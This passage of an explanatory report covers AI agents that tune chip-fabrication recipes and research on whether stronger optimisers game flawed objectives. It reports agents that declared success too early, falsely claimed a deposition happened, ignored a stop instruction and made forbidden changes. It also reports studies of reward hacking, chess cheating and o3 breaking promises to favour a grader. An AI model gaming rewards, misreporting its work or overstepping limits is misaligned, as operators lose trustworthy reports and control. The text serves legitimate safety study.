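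The agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs, which covered five simulated processes, two models and two starting points. Most of the results were good, with half the runs ending within about 2% of saturated growth and three-quarters within about 5%. The weakest results came from runs that started from short doses in a process where both gases react slowly.

| Starting doses | Model | Average final doses (first / second gas) | Average number of experiments | Average growth, as a share of the saturated value |
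|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | o3 | 3.2 s / 3.6 s | 26 | 92% |
| 0.2 s | GPT-5 | 2.5 s / 3.2 s | 18 | 86% |
| 2 s | o3 | 5.3 s / 4.8 s | 10 | 99% |
| 2 s | GPT-5 | 5.5 s / 4.7 s | 8 | 99% |

Each row averages ten runs. The gap between 92% and 86% could be due to chance, because individual runs varied a lot, but the gap between short and long starting doses is much clearer.

The simulator's formula helps to explain why an agent might stop too soon:

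growth = saturated growth × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two doses, and k₁ and k₂ describe how quickly each gas reacts. Another simulated process has k₁ = 1 per second. If its second dose is long, a first dose of t₁ seconds gives 1 − e^(−t₁) of the saturated growth, which is 63% after 1 second, 86% after 2, 95% after 3 and 99% after 5.

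Suppose an agent gradually lengthens the dose from 0.2 seconds. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds raises growth by 15 percentage points, but going from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds raises it by only 2.5. The curve seems to have levelled off, although growth at 2.2 seconds is still 11 points below saturation. A bigger step would reveal this gap, since a 4-second dose gives 98% of saturated growth. An agent that starts from 2 seconds is more likely to compare long doses, which probably explains its better results.

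A short dose of one gas can also create a false plateau for the other. In the same process, k₂ is 4 per second, so if the second dose stays at 0.2 seconds, growth levels off at 55% of the saturated value however long the first dose is. An agent that doesn't know the saturated value can't tell from that curve alone that the plateau is false. Yanguas-Gil's instructions included a warning that both doses need checking, and in every set of runs the average second dose ended at 0.9 seconds or more.

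Some processes combine a fast reaction with a slow one. *Reactor scale simulations of ALD and ALE* (2021) describes a simulation in which such a process looked saturated after half a second, while its slow reaction was still going. After one second, coverage was almost even across the whole wafer but still 10% below its final value, so a check of evenness would have missed the shortfall. On a process of this type, Yanguas-Gil's agents averaged 93% and 94% of saturated growth from short starting doses, and 98% and 99% from long ones.

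If growth is 86% of the expected value, 100 cycles produce a film 8.6 nanometres thick instead of 10. An engineer could add cycles, but an unsaturated process is also more sensitive to the dose. In the example with k₁ = 1, a spot that receives 10% less gas than intended gets a film 3.5% thinner after a 2-second dose, but only 0.4% thinner after a 5-second dose.

The instructions may be part of the problem, because they did not say how close to saturation was close enough. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) reports that people usually work with the dose that reaches a high fraction of the plateau, conventionally 95%, and that this dose is the hardest feature of the curve to determine because the curve is nearly flat there. An agent that stopped at 97% therefore gave a reasonable answer to a vague request, but one that stopped at 86% did not.

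Yanguas-Gil also tested whether the agents could recognise a process that never saturates. The simulator added steady extra growth during the first dose. Three of ten runs identified the problem when the extra growth was 5% of normal growth per second, six did at 8%, and five did at 10%. The runs that tried longer doses were more likely to get it right. At the 5% rate, lengthening the dose from 1 to 2 seconds adds only 5% of normal growth, which an agent could easily mistake for the last part of an ordinary saturation curve, while lengthening it from 1 to 15 seconds adds 70%.

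Yanguas-Gil read the models' written reasoning and found it largely sound. The agents used the concept of a plateau correctly and looked for one, but had sometimes collected too little data to tell a real plateau from a false one. Giving the o3 agent its own earlier reasoning did not help. On the process with k₁ = 1, growth under its recipes averaged 94–96% of saturation with that reasoning and 96–97% without it.

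Yanguas-Gil plotted the experiments from two sets of ten runs. Three of the final recipes in one set and four in the other were dose combinations that the agent had never tried. A recipe between two tested points will probably work on a smooth simulated curve, but an engineer would want to run it once on a real tool before calling it optimised. The flag could also be wrong in the other direction. One later run ended as a failure because the step that converts the model's analysis into flags misread the analysis as a finding that the process does not saturate.

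### What newer models add

o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, August 2026) reviews the field but does not repeat the dose-tuning test with newer models. It gives scores for nine models on a simpler test, from work in which Yanguas-Gil, Jones, Kim and others connected an agent to a real deposition reactor. Each question needs one correct command. Some name the gases to use, while others name only the material to grow, so the model has to work out the chemistry.

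Most models had nearly perfect scores when the question named the gases. GPT-4o scored 1.0 on those questions but 0.72 when it had to choose the gases itself. On the harder questions, o3 scored 0.96, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.93, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.85 and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78. Models tended to do worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on chemistry that seems backwards, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal.

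These scores do not measure whether any of the nine models would stop tuning too early, because the test ends after one answer, which a program compares with the correct command. The review recommends also testing whether agents fail safely, for example by interrupting a run or asking for clarification when uncertain. Its reason applies directly to fabs, where contamination or low yield can spread through several process steps before anyone detects it.

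*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 in simulations of real laboratories, suggests that accepting an explanation too soon is still a problem. Of the 16 runs that scored zero, 12 failed because of a decision about the experiments, most often accepting a mechanism without a test that could rule out the alternatives. Only 8 of 21 failed runs had spent at least 90% of their budget, so running out of budget was seldom the obvious cause. The tasks differ from dose tuning, so these results do not show how often Opus 5.5 would choose an unsaturated recipe.

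### Spending permitted slack in lithography

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, had an agent try to improve a different kind of recipe, the one followed by software that adjusts the masks used to print chips. A tool prints a chip pattern by shining light through a mask, but the finest details come out distorted. Engineers compensate by using the software to change the shapes on the mask so that the printed pattern comes closer to the design. The recipe contains general settings and often thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns.

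The agent, also called VPEvolve, changes this recipe and then runs commercial software to simulate the printed result; no wafers were printed. After each trial, the language model records lessons to consult before the next one. The main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, with ten trials for each of 20 small pieces of a chip layout. Ten pieces came from the Poly layer, which forms the transistors' gates, and ten from Metal1, the lowest layer of wiring.

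Li and colleagues mainly measured three things. The largest edge error is the greatest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, and the mean error is the average distance. Process variation is the average width of the band within which the edges move when focus and exposure change.

A program decides whether to keep each new recipe. Mean error and process variation may not exceed 102% of their values under the starting recipe, and the mask must pass manufacturing checks. Among recipes that meet these limits, the program keeps the one with the smallest maximum edge error. Process variation otherwise matters only for breaking ties. For example, the program would keep a recipe that has a maximum error of 5.36 nanometres and raises variation by 1.9% over one that has a maximum error of 5.37 nanometres and lowers variation by 5%.

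The results on the Poly layer show the effect of this rule. The table compares VPEvolve with two of the six other agent methods and with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search.

| Method | Largest edge error (nm) | Mean error (nm) | Process variation (nm) | Change in variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.294 | 0.854 | 7.281 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.909 | 0.827 | 7.300 | +0.3% |
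| ReAct | 16.501 | 0.817 | 7.120 | −2.2% |
| ACE | 16.697 | 0.783 | 6.905 | −5.2% |
| VPEvolve | 5.361 | 0.645 | 7.398 | +1.6% |

VPEvolve reduced the largest error far more than any other method, but it raised variation by about 1.6% on average, where the rules allow up to 2%. The other six agent methods all lowered variation. On Metal1, VPEvolve reduced the largest error from 22.052 to 15.692 nanometres and raised variation by only 0.1%.

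Every final recipe met the limit on variation, which Li and colleagues chose before the search. The trade also looks like a good one for a fab, since the largest error fell by 12.9 nanometres while the band of variation widened by 0.12. The result is fine if the manufacturer doesn't mind a 2% increase in variation. However, 2% is a round number, and an engineer might choose it to allow for small fluctuations without intending the search to use all of it. The search can still do so if its objective ignores variation inside the limit.

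The other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the extra variation was necessary. Li and colleagues tested four reduced versions of VPEvolve, each without part of its system for learning from trials. On Poly, their largest errors were 8.1, 6.2, 5.9 and 5.5 nanometres, and they raised variation by 0.5%, 1.3%, 1.6% and 1.8% respectively. Within ten trials, then, versions with a smaller largest error mostly raised variation more.

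In two longer runs, however, which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 100 trials instead of ten, the agent lowered the largest error without increasing variation. It reduced the largest error to 4.477 nanometres on one piece of the Poly layer, where variation fell by 6.01%, and to 10.912 nanometres on one piece of Metal1, where variation fell by 8.13%. The selection rule gave the agent almost no reason to reduce variation, so the drop in variation was probably a side effect of better corrections.

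The researchers also ran the ten-trial experiment with six other models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. On Poly, the models' average largest errors ranged from 7.7 to 10.3 nanometres, and variation ranged from 0.7% below to 1.0% above its starting value. These results are a poor test of whether more capable models use more slack, because settings differed between models. For example, the researchers switched off extended reasoning for Claude and GPT but left it on at a low level for Gemini and GLM.

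The limit on mean error is even looser, because it is set relative to the starting recipe and does not tighten as the agent lowers the error. On Poly, VPEvolve reduced the mean error from 0.854 to 0.645 nanometres. It could then have let the mean error rise by 35% and still met the limit.

One comparison shows how an agent can lose average accuracy in this way. Li and colleagues continued some searches from the same point, either with general settings only or with local rules as well. On five pieces of Metal1, the agent with local rules ended with a largest error 3% lower (18.012 nanometres against 18.583) but a mean error 11% higher. With so few pieces, the difference in the largest error could easily be chance. Both results met the limits, and the selection rule ranked the one with the higher mean error as better.

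An average can also hide a local problem. Suppose a piece of layout contains 100 micrometres of edge, and a new recipe widens the band by 10 nanometres along one micrometre of it. Average variation rises by only 0.1 nanometres, or 1.4%, which is within the limit, but the chip might fail at that spot. The researchers calculated the largest edge error only at the normal focus and exposure, so it would reveal the problem only if the edge were also out of place under those conditions.

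The software measures edge error at fixed points one nanometre apart, so it is unlikely to miss an error between them. However, it excludes the first and last 25 nanometres of every edge, including those at corners and line ends. Li and colleagues ran each final recipe a second time, but with the same measurements on the same layout. They report no separate check of the excluded strips and no test of a finished recipe on a layout that the agent had not used for tuning. Nothing suggests that the agent moved errors into the strips. To rule this out, a fab could measure the strips once, after tuning, and run the recipe on a new piece of the chip.

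### Recipes for a real sputtering tool

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write recipes for a magnetron sputtering tool in a university laboratory. The tool makes X-ray mirrors by using a plasma to knock atoms off a block of material and onto a surface. Each mirror in the study has 30 pairs of carbon and ruthenium layers. The thickness of a pair, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at a given angle. The target period was 6.85 nanometres.

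The agent used Claude Opus 5 in a software emulator of the tool and for the first attempt on the real tool, when nothing was deposited. Claude Fable 5.1 then wrote the recipes for all the mirrors. A separate language-model session had read the laboratory's records and supplied the deposition rates, so the agent could calculate the layer times directly. The carbon layer was to be 5.377 nanometres thick, or 78.5% of the period, which takes about 133.4 seconds at the recorded rate of 0.0403 nanometres per second.

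Before any deposition, the researchers decided to count a mirror as a success if its average period was within 3% of the reference. They measured the mirrors by X-ray reflectivity, and people entered every measurement used for scoring. The agent could write only to its own section of the laboratory's electronic notebook, so it could not change its scores.

| Mirror | Carbon / ruthenium time per pair | Average period | Difference from target | Ruthenium share (target 21.5%) |
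|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 133.4 s / 31.3 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Second, same recipe | 133.4 s / 31.3 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| After first correction | 103.6 s / 37.3 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% | 19.2% |
| After second correction | 103.0 s / 43.3 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% | 20.8% |

The first two mirrors failed mainly because carbon now grew about 30% faster than the records showed. Earlier in 2026, a person's recipe with nearly identical times, 133 and 31 seconds, had produced a period of 6.854 nanometres on the same tool. The agent's arithmetic was therefore correct, but its inputs no longer matched the tool's behaviour, which makes this a calibration fault rather than a fault in the objective.

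The agent then calculated new rates from the two failed mirrors. It assumed that each layer starts to grow only after a delay of 6.07 seconds, so thickness = rate × (time − 6.07). With a carbon rate of 0.05516 nanometres per second, the required 5.377 nanometres takes 103.55 seconds. On the next mirror, the carbon growth rate was within 0.6% of the prediction, and most of the remaining error was in the ruthenium.

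This mirror's average period was 2.26% off target, but its first pair of layers alone was 3.23% off, which would have failed. Because the researchers had chosen in advance to score the average, they could not pick whichever figure gave the better result.

The second correction's advantage over the first is less certain. The improvement from 2.26% to 0.79% is smaller than the 1.7% spread in average period across three earlier runs by people with identical layer times, and the researchers made only one mirror with each corrected recipe. The drop from about 20%, however, is far too large to be ordinary variation.

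The researchers had also planned to have a person write a recipe in the same new format, to separate the agent's mistakes from any effect of a recent software change. They never deposited a mirror from a human-written recipe, so they compared the agent's mirrors with the target period instead. A person working from the same outdated rates would probably also have missed by about 20%, but the study cannot show whether that person would have corrected the error faster or slower than the agent.

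Penkov founded and owns the company that sells the control software and the electronic notebook. Another author is a minority shareholder, and a third is a director of the company that built the deposition system. They therefore have an interest in showing that an agent can use these products, but they also published a list of 16 defects, many in the company's own software. The authors fitted the reflectivity curves that gave the scores themselves, although the peak positions largely determine the average period.

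The list attributes none of the defects to the agent. The paper describes the agent's five poor decisions separately because it defines a defect as a fault in the software or its description. Anyone who read only the list would therefore think too highly of the agent.

People also amended the agent's instructions seven times, three times to add process knowledge that the calibration record lacked. An author stopped one attempt after seeing that no plasma had formed. The agent made the calculations, wrote the recipes, handled recurring pauses and chose the corrections, but with this much human help, the result is best described as successful recipe writing under supervision.

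### A valid recipe and a bad mirror

The control software checked the recipe for the first two mirrors and found nothing wrong. This kind of validator checks whether the tool can read the commands. It had no model of the film, so it could not tell that the carbon layers would be too thick. It also missed a wrong parameter name, which showed up only when the recipe ran.

In one run, an operator forgot to load the glass substrate for a mirror. The agent's recipe ran through every step without an alarm and deposited its layers on an empty holder. The tool has no sensor for a missing substrate, so neither the software nor the agent could detect the mistake. The researchers discovered it the same day when they went to measure the film's thickness.

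Testing on the emulator would not have caught either problem. Emulators can also share a fault with the instructions they are meant to test. Before the chamber runs, one of the authors noticed that the configuration file had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. The emulator used the same file, so recipes that chose the wrong gas had worked perfectly there.

A quick measurement of the real process would have been more useful than further checks on the text. Penkov and colleagues mention a self-driving evaporation system that grows a calibration layer on every sample. A single carbon calibration layer would probably have revealed the 30% rate error before the agent made a whole mirror. In a fab, this measurement would take tool time and perhaps a test wafer, which usually cost much less than a spoiled production lot.

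### Who decided that the recipe had worked

The three studies differ in who or what decided that a recipe was good, and each arrangement left something out.

| Study | Process | Judge of success | What could be wrong without changing the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanguas-Gil | Simulated deposition | The agent | Growth well below saturation |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated lithography | A program with fixed limits | Errors near the ends of edges; weaknesses on other layouts |
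| Penkov and colleagues | Real sputtering tool | People's measurements and a threshold set beforehand | Anything other than the average period and the number of reflectivity peaks |

In the dose-tuning study, the agent reported success in 199 of 200 runs, whether the film grew at 86% or 99% of the saturated rate, so its verdict carried almost no information. A laboratory that used this verdict to choose between the two models would have rated GPT-5 perfect and o3 nearly perfect, although GPT-5 had the lower average growth on the slow process. More capable models may not solve this. In *CURA* (2026), which covers ordinary computer tasks, the stronger of two agents was right in 80.7% of its claims to have finished, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. However, the stronger agent never reported a failure, while the weaker one did so 142 times.

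Self-judgement by the agent could have misled Penkov and colleagues in the same way. After the first full mirror run, the recipe had no validation errors and the log showed every step complete with no alarms. On that evidence alone, the run would have looked like a success, but an external X-ray measurement showed that the mirror had a 20% error. The agent did make one useful self-assessment when it predicted, before the last mirror was made, that the period would fall between 6.78 and 6.92 nanometres. Other people's measurements could have disproved that prediction, but the result of 6.796 nanometres confirmed it.

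An external evaluation can still miss faults in properties it does not measure. Each of the four mirrors has a ruthenium layer beneath the first pair of layers that should have been 19.7 nanometres thick but was about 13.1 nanometres, a third too thin. The agent kept the original time for this layer even after the fits showed the shortfall, because it considered that part of the fit unreliable. The score did not include the layer's thickness, so the last two mirrors passed.

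### Error or gaming

The evidence suggests that the dose-tuning agents made ordinary errors rather than gaming their task, which they could end by setting a flag to declare success. Nobody had trained them on this flag, and their written reasoning shows a search for a real plateau. They also asked for more experiments when the task was harder, although they could have set the flag in the first round. On the slow process, the o3 agent averaged 26 experiments from short starting doses, compared with 13 on a fast one.

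Rewarding the same flag would be dangerous. If a developer trained agents to maximise the share of runs they reported as successful, an agent could improve its score by stopping earlier, without improving the film. That would be gaming by the definition used here. None of the three teams set up their agent this way, and experiments on whether stronger models exploit such rewards come from other fields.

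VPEvolve's increase in process variation fits neither description, because the agent found recipes that ranked higher under the stated rules and reduced the largest edge error, which engineers care about. If the manufacturer would object to the extra variation, the fault is in the 2% limit. The manufacturer could tighten that limit, or give variation a weight in the objective so that an increase is accepted only when other improvements outweigh it.

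In the sputtering study, the agent could have improved its score without improving the mirror as much, but it did not. After the first correction, the period was 0.155 nanometres too short because the ruthenium layers were too thin. Adding about 2.8 seconds to each carbon layer would have brought the period to 6.85 nanometres but lowered the ruthenium share to 18.8%. The agent instead lengthened the ruthenium time by 6 seconds and left the carbon time almost unchanged. This raised the ruthenium share to 20.8%, closer to the requested 21.5%, even though the pass mark did not depend on the share.

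The agent's reports were less reliable than its recipes. After the first attempt, it claimed that part of the ruthenium base layer had been deposited, although no plasma had formed and nothing had reached the glass. In a later run, it wrongly claimed that the gas had reached the pressure needed to start the plasma. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded, and the claim about the base layer nearly fits that definition.

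Faulty signals probably explain much of both errors. In the first attempt, the power-supply readings were out of date, so the agent could not see that the plasma was missing. In the later run, a brief rush of gas satisfied the command that waits for the right pressure, so the recipe continued. Neither mistaken claim raised the agent's score or appeared in a recipe. They would still matter in a fab, where the next engineer might rely on the agent's report to decide what to do with a wafer lot.

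Two other decisions look more like a difference in priorities. When the control software rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for a change instead of stopping as its instructions required. When the researchers let it choose how to use the last deposition, it made a single ruthenium film instead of another mirror. One author thought this helped the agent's model of deposition rates more than it helped the study, which needed another mirror. The film confirmed that ruthenium was growing 36% more slowly than recorded, which explained the thin base layer, but the experiments ended before the agent could use the result.

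## Whether stronger optimisers game their objectives more

Factory studies rarely change an agent's ability while keeping its objective the same. The clearest experiments that do so come from other tasks, such as simulated traffic and computer programming, so applying their results to a fab requires justification.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic study. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the video game Riverraid. They paired each flawed reward with a "true" reward that described what they wanted, then trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. Their main measure of an agent's strength was the size of its neural network, which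 they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

Larger agents earned less true reward with five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, true reward fell abruptly because the agents switched to a different strategy at a certain size.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small agents join the motorway, which slows the other traffic a little, while larger agents stop the car on the slip road so that nobody else has to brake. For example, all 20 cars might travel at 18 metres per second if the car joined, while the other 19 would travel at 20 if it stopped. Stopping would then raise the average speed from 18 to 19 metres per second, even though the car would never reach its destination. Testing only small agents would have given an engineer little warning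 of this behaviour.

Correlation between the flawed and true rewards gave little protection against gaming. In most of the cases examined, the two rewards still rose and fell together across a trained agent's runs, even where larger agents did worse on the true reward.

It is debatable whether some of the five cases show harm. Larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as harm only because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, which might matter most to a patient who struggles to pay. In the epidemic task, many health officials would prefer the larger agent, which imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost true reward because early restrictions are unpopular.

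Greater size did no harm with the other four rewards. One of them encouraged Riverraid agents to survive longer and shoot less. The true reward was the game score, which comes partly from destroying enemies. Larger agents shot less but flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. As in the economists' model, an incomplete objective does little harm when what it omits improves along with what it rewards. Some agents still exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

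Pan and colleagues also varied optimiser strength through training length and the precision of the agents' actions. In Riverraid, the training reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, and as training continued, the true reward first rose and then fell. In the traffic task, agents that could adjust a car's acceleration in finer steps earned about the same flawed reward as agents limited to coarse steps, but less true reward.

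The study shows that a stronger agent can do worse under an unchanged objective, and that the decline can be sudden. The researchers designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so the figure of five out of nine does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

### Language models trained for longer

Companies also train language models with reinforcement learning, using a program called a grader to set the reward. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

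Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

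The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Saved version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the invented grader that rewards finishing changed little. The one that rewards honesty almost stopped it from breaking the promise.

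Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. Later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the later versions had simply learned the documents better.

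Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Switching the grader's supposed preference shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

Siding with the grader is not always gaming, because a model with this tendency is likely to behave well wherever the grader is sound.

The result may not apply to all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR), and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the tendency.

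### How a behaviour spreads in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. This lets researchers test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

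*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary theory, under which a trait spreads if it tends to occur together with success. In a small demonstration, the reward never depended on the trait itself, but the trait still became more common when it tended to accompany well-rewarded actions and rarer when it tended to accompany badly rewarded ones.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for the speed of this process. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, and those attempts score better than average by a normalised amount Ā. Each batch of training then raises the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to repeat it, by

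Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that never appears gains nothing, however well it would score. With the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts gains weight ten times as fast as one that appears in 1%. Gaming could therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The Beam team fitted the constant to one training run and compared the rule's predictions with the results of 318 runs. They found that using both prevalence and advantage predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone.

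Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the onset of gaming. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on programming problems with known loopholes, in 325 runs that produced more than 19.3 million attempts. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half the attempts exploited a loophole.

A model that gamed more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. More attempts at each problem brought the onset of gaming forward, as did moving from easy problems to hard ones. More attempts mean more search, so the first result is direct evidence that stronger optimisation can lead to earlier gaming.

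Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset of gaming for eight untried ways of training the larger one. The typical prediction was 11.3% away from the observed median, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of onset was 0.85. Five real runs of the same training method predicted onset less accurately, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies widely by chance. The simulator also helped them find orderings of the same problems that let training continue 96.6% longer before gaming took over. These predictions all concern the same pool of problems, so they don't show that the simulator would work on a new kind of loophole.

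Variety in training may matter too. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage attention to the grader, because this strategy scores well on many tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model, in which sufficiently varied training makes reasoning about reward dominate even when it starts out very rare. If this is right, a general language-model agent is more likely to learn to attend to the grader than a dispatching agent trained on only one simulated fab.

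### Newer models and reported rates

Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a test by Palisade Research in which language models had to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs, and the later o3 cheated in 88% of its runs. Because the models could not win by playing fairly, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary work.

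Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, report gaming rates from a more practical job, repairing faulty software services. They ran ten models on 20 tasks, for 3,000 trials, and had four language models judge the records. On the 2,272 trials that all four scored, individual judges put between 0% and 3.2% in the most serious class of gaming and flagged between 15.0% and 68.3% as at least suspicious. The judges disagreed too much to tell from these rates whether the stronger models gamed more.

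Changes that the task did not permit are easier to count. The table gives approximate shares of all trials for five of the models, calculated from the published failure counts.

| Model | Successful repairs | Failed after a forbidden change | Failed by declaring success too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 7% | 18% |
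| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 4% | 11% |

Opus 5.5 succeeded more often than Opus 5, and its runs failed because of a forbidden change about half as often. The figures probably understate slightly how often the GPT-6 models made forbidden changes, because Fu and colleagues put each failure in one class and checked first whether the agent had run out of time, which these models did most often. Many of the forbidden changes may also have been honest mistakes. Still, more capable models made fewer forbidden changes.

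Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, mostly excluding staged tests of whether an AI system will misbehave. They argue that large general-purpose models have not removed the old problems and can make them worse. The accounts show how widely surprising behaviour occurs, but not how often, because nobody counted the projects where nothing surprising happened.

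Strong optimisation can work well. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that players at first took for an operator's error. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was exactly what its developers wanted, so better search served them well. An engineer who saw an equally strange process recipe would find it hard to tell at first whether the optimiser had discovered a better process or exploited a flaw in the objective.

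### The same model with a different reward

Changing an optimiser's reward can affect gaming as much as changing its strength. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first tried one reward for how concerning the findings were and another for identifying a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

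Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and planted nothing in half the training cases. The auditor improved steadily over three passes through the training data, finishing with an audit-quality score of 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms. Including cases with nothing planted was necessary to keep false alarms low. Similarly, an inspection detector that earned credit only for catching bad panels would do best by rejecting every panel.

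In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness directly. After 100 training steps, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in subjects outside its training and did better on alignment tests. Results on other models were much weaker. The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more gaming.

### Whether the results carry over to a fab

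A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could train dispatching agents of several sizes on the same reward in the same simulated fab, then record outcomes the reward leaves out, such as late lots. Until someone publishes such a test, the case for or against transfer to factories rests mostly on argument.

The basic mechanism should carry over to factory process control, because a stronger search compares more recipes and is more likely to find one whose predicted result is wrong. Many dispatching agents also train in simulators, which may have bugs like the one in Riverraid. An engineer would probably notice a plane that never moved, but a bug that let one kind of tool change finish slightly too fast would be harder to spot.

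A general agent could also affect more of the plant than a controller that sets only a process time. Suppose eight chambers make films that are 1 nanometre off target and two make films that are 6 nanometres off. If the fab measures all ten, the average error is 2 nanometres. An agent in charge of both recipes and measurement plans could halve the measured average by skipping the two bad chambers, without improving any wafers. Today's run-to-run controllers can't do this.

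One objection is that physical measurements are hard to alter. A language model may be able to edit the file that holds its test score, but it can't edit the thickness an X-ray gauge measures. This is a good reason to expect less tampering in a fab, at least where the agent has no access to the gauge's calibration or records. Accurate measurements protect less well against an incomplete objective. The traffic agent raised the actual average speed by stopping the car, without falsifying any speeds. Similarly, a polishing agent could reach its target removal rate while making the wafers less even. Virtual metrology offers even less protection because its readings are predictions.

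Fabs also limit recipe settings. Pan and colleagues' result with coarse and fine control suggests that restricting an agent's actions can help even when its reward is flawed. However, limiting each setting separately may still allow a large combined change. If 20 settings can each move by 1%, and each move raises the same film property by 1%, that property could rise by 22% in total. The mask-tuning agent used part of a permitted 2% increase in process variation, so a search may also use a tolerance to improve its objective.

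Requalification, the testing that a changed process must pass before a fab uses it for products, limits how quickly a fab can try new recipes. If it took two weeks per recipe, a fab could try 26 a year in sequence, compared with the millions of attempts in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Gaming that needs many trials on real wafers would have little chance to develop. But an agent can search in a simulator and submit only the highest-scoring recipe for requalification. Those tests will catch a fault in a property that engineers measure, but may miss one that shortens the chip's life. Run-to-run controllers also change their settings too often for a fab to requalify every adjustment.

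A stronger optimiser may also have little left to gain. Li, Du and Jiang's simulated polishing controller was already close to the lowest error that random noise allowed, so a more capable controller could hardly have improved on that objective. Scheduling a whole fab or searching thousands of mask rules leaves much more room for improvement, so a flawed objective could do more harm there.

The most hopeful argument is that a stronger model may better understand what engineers want. The sputtering agent corrected the layer that was actually too thin, even though a cruder change would have earned a passing score, and the newer models in *Incident-Arena* made fewer forbidden changes. But understanding a request does not guarantee following it. The late version of o3 often discussed the conflict in its reasoning before it broke its promise. The hopeful argument also applies only to models that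 have learned about human aims from text. Enlarging a dispatching network does not teach it anything that its inputs and reward leave out.

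## Specification and monitoring practices, and the evidence for each

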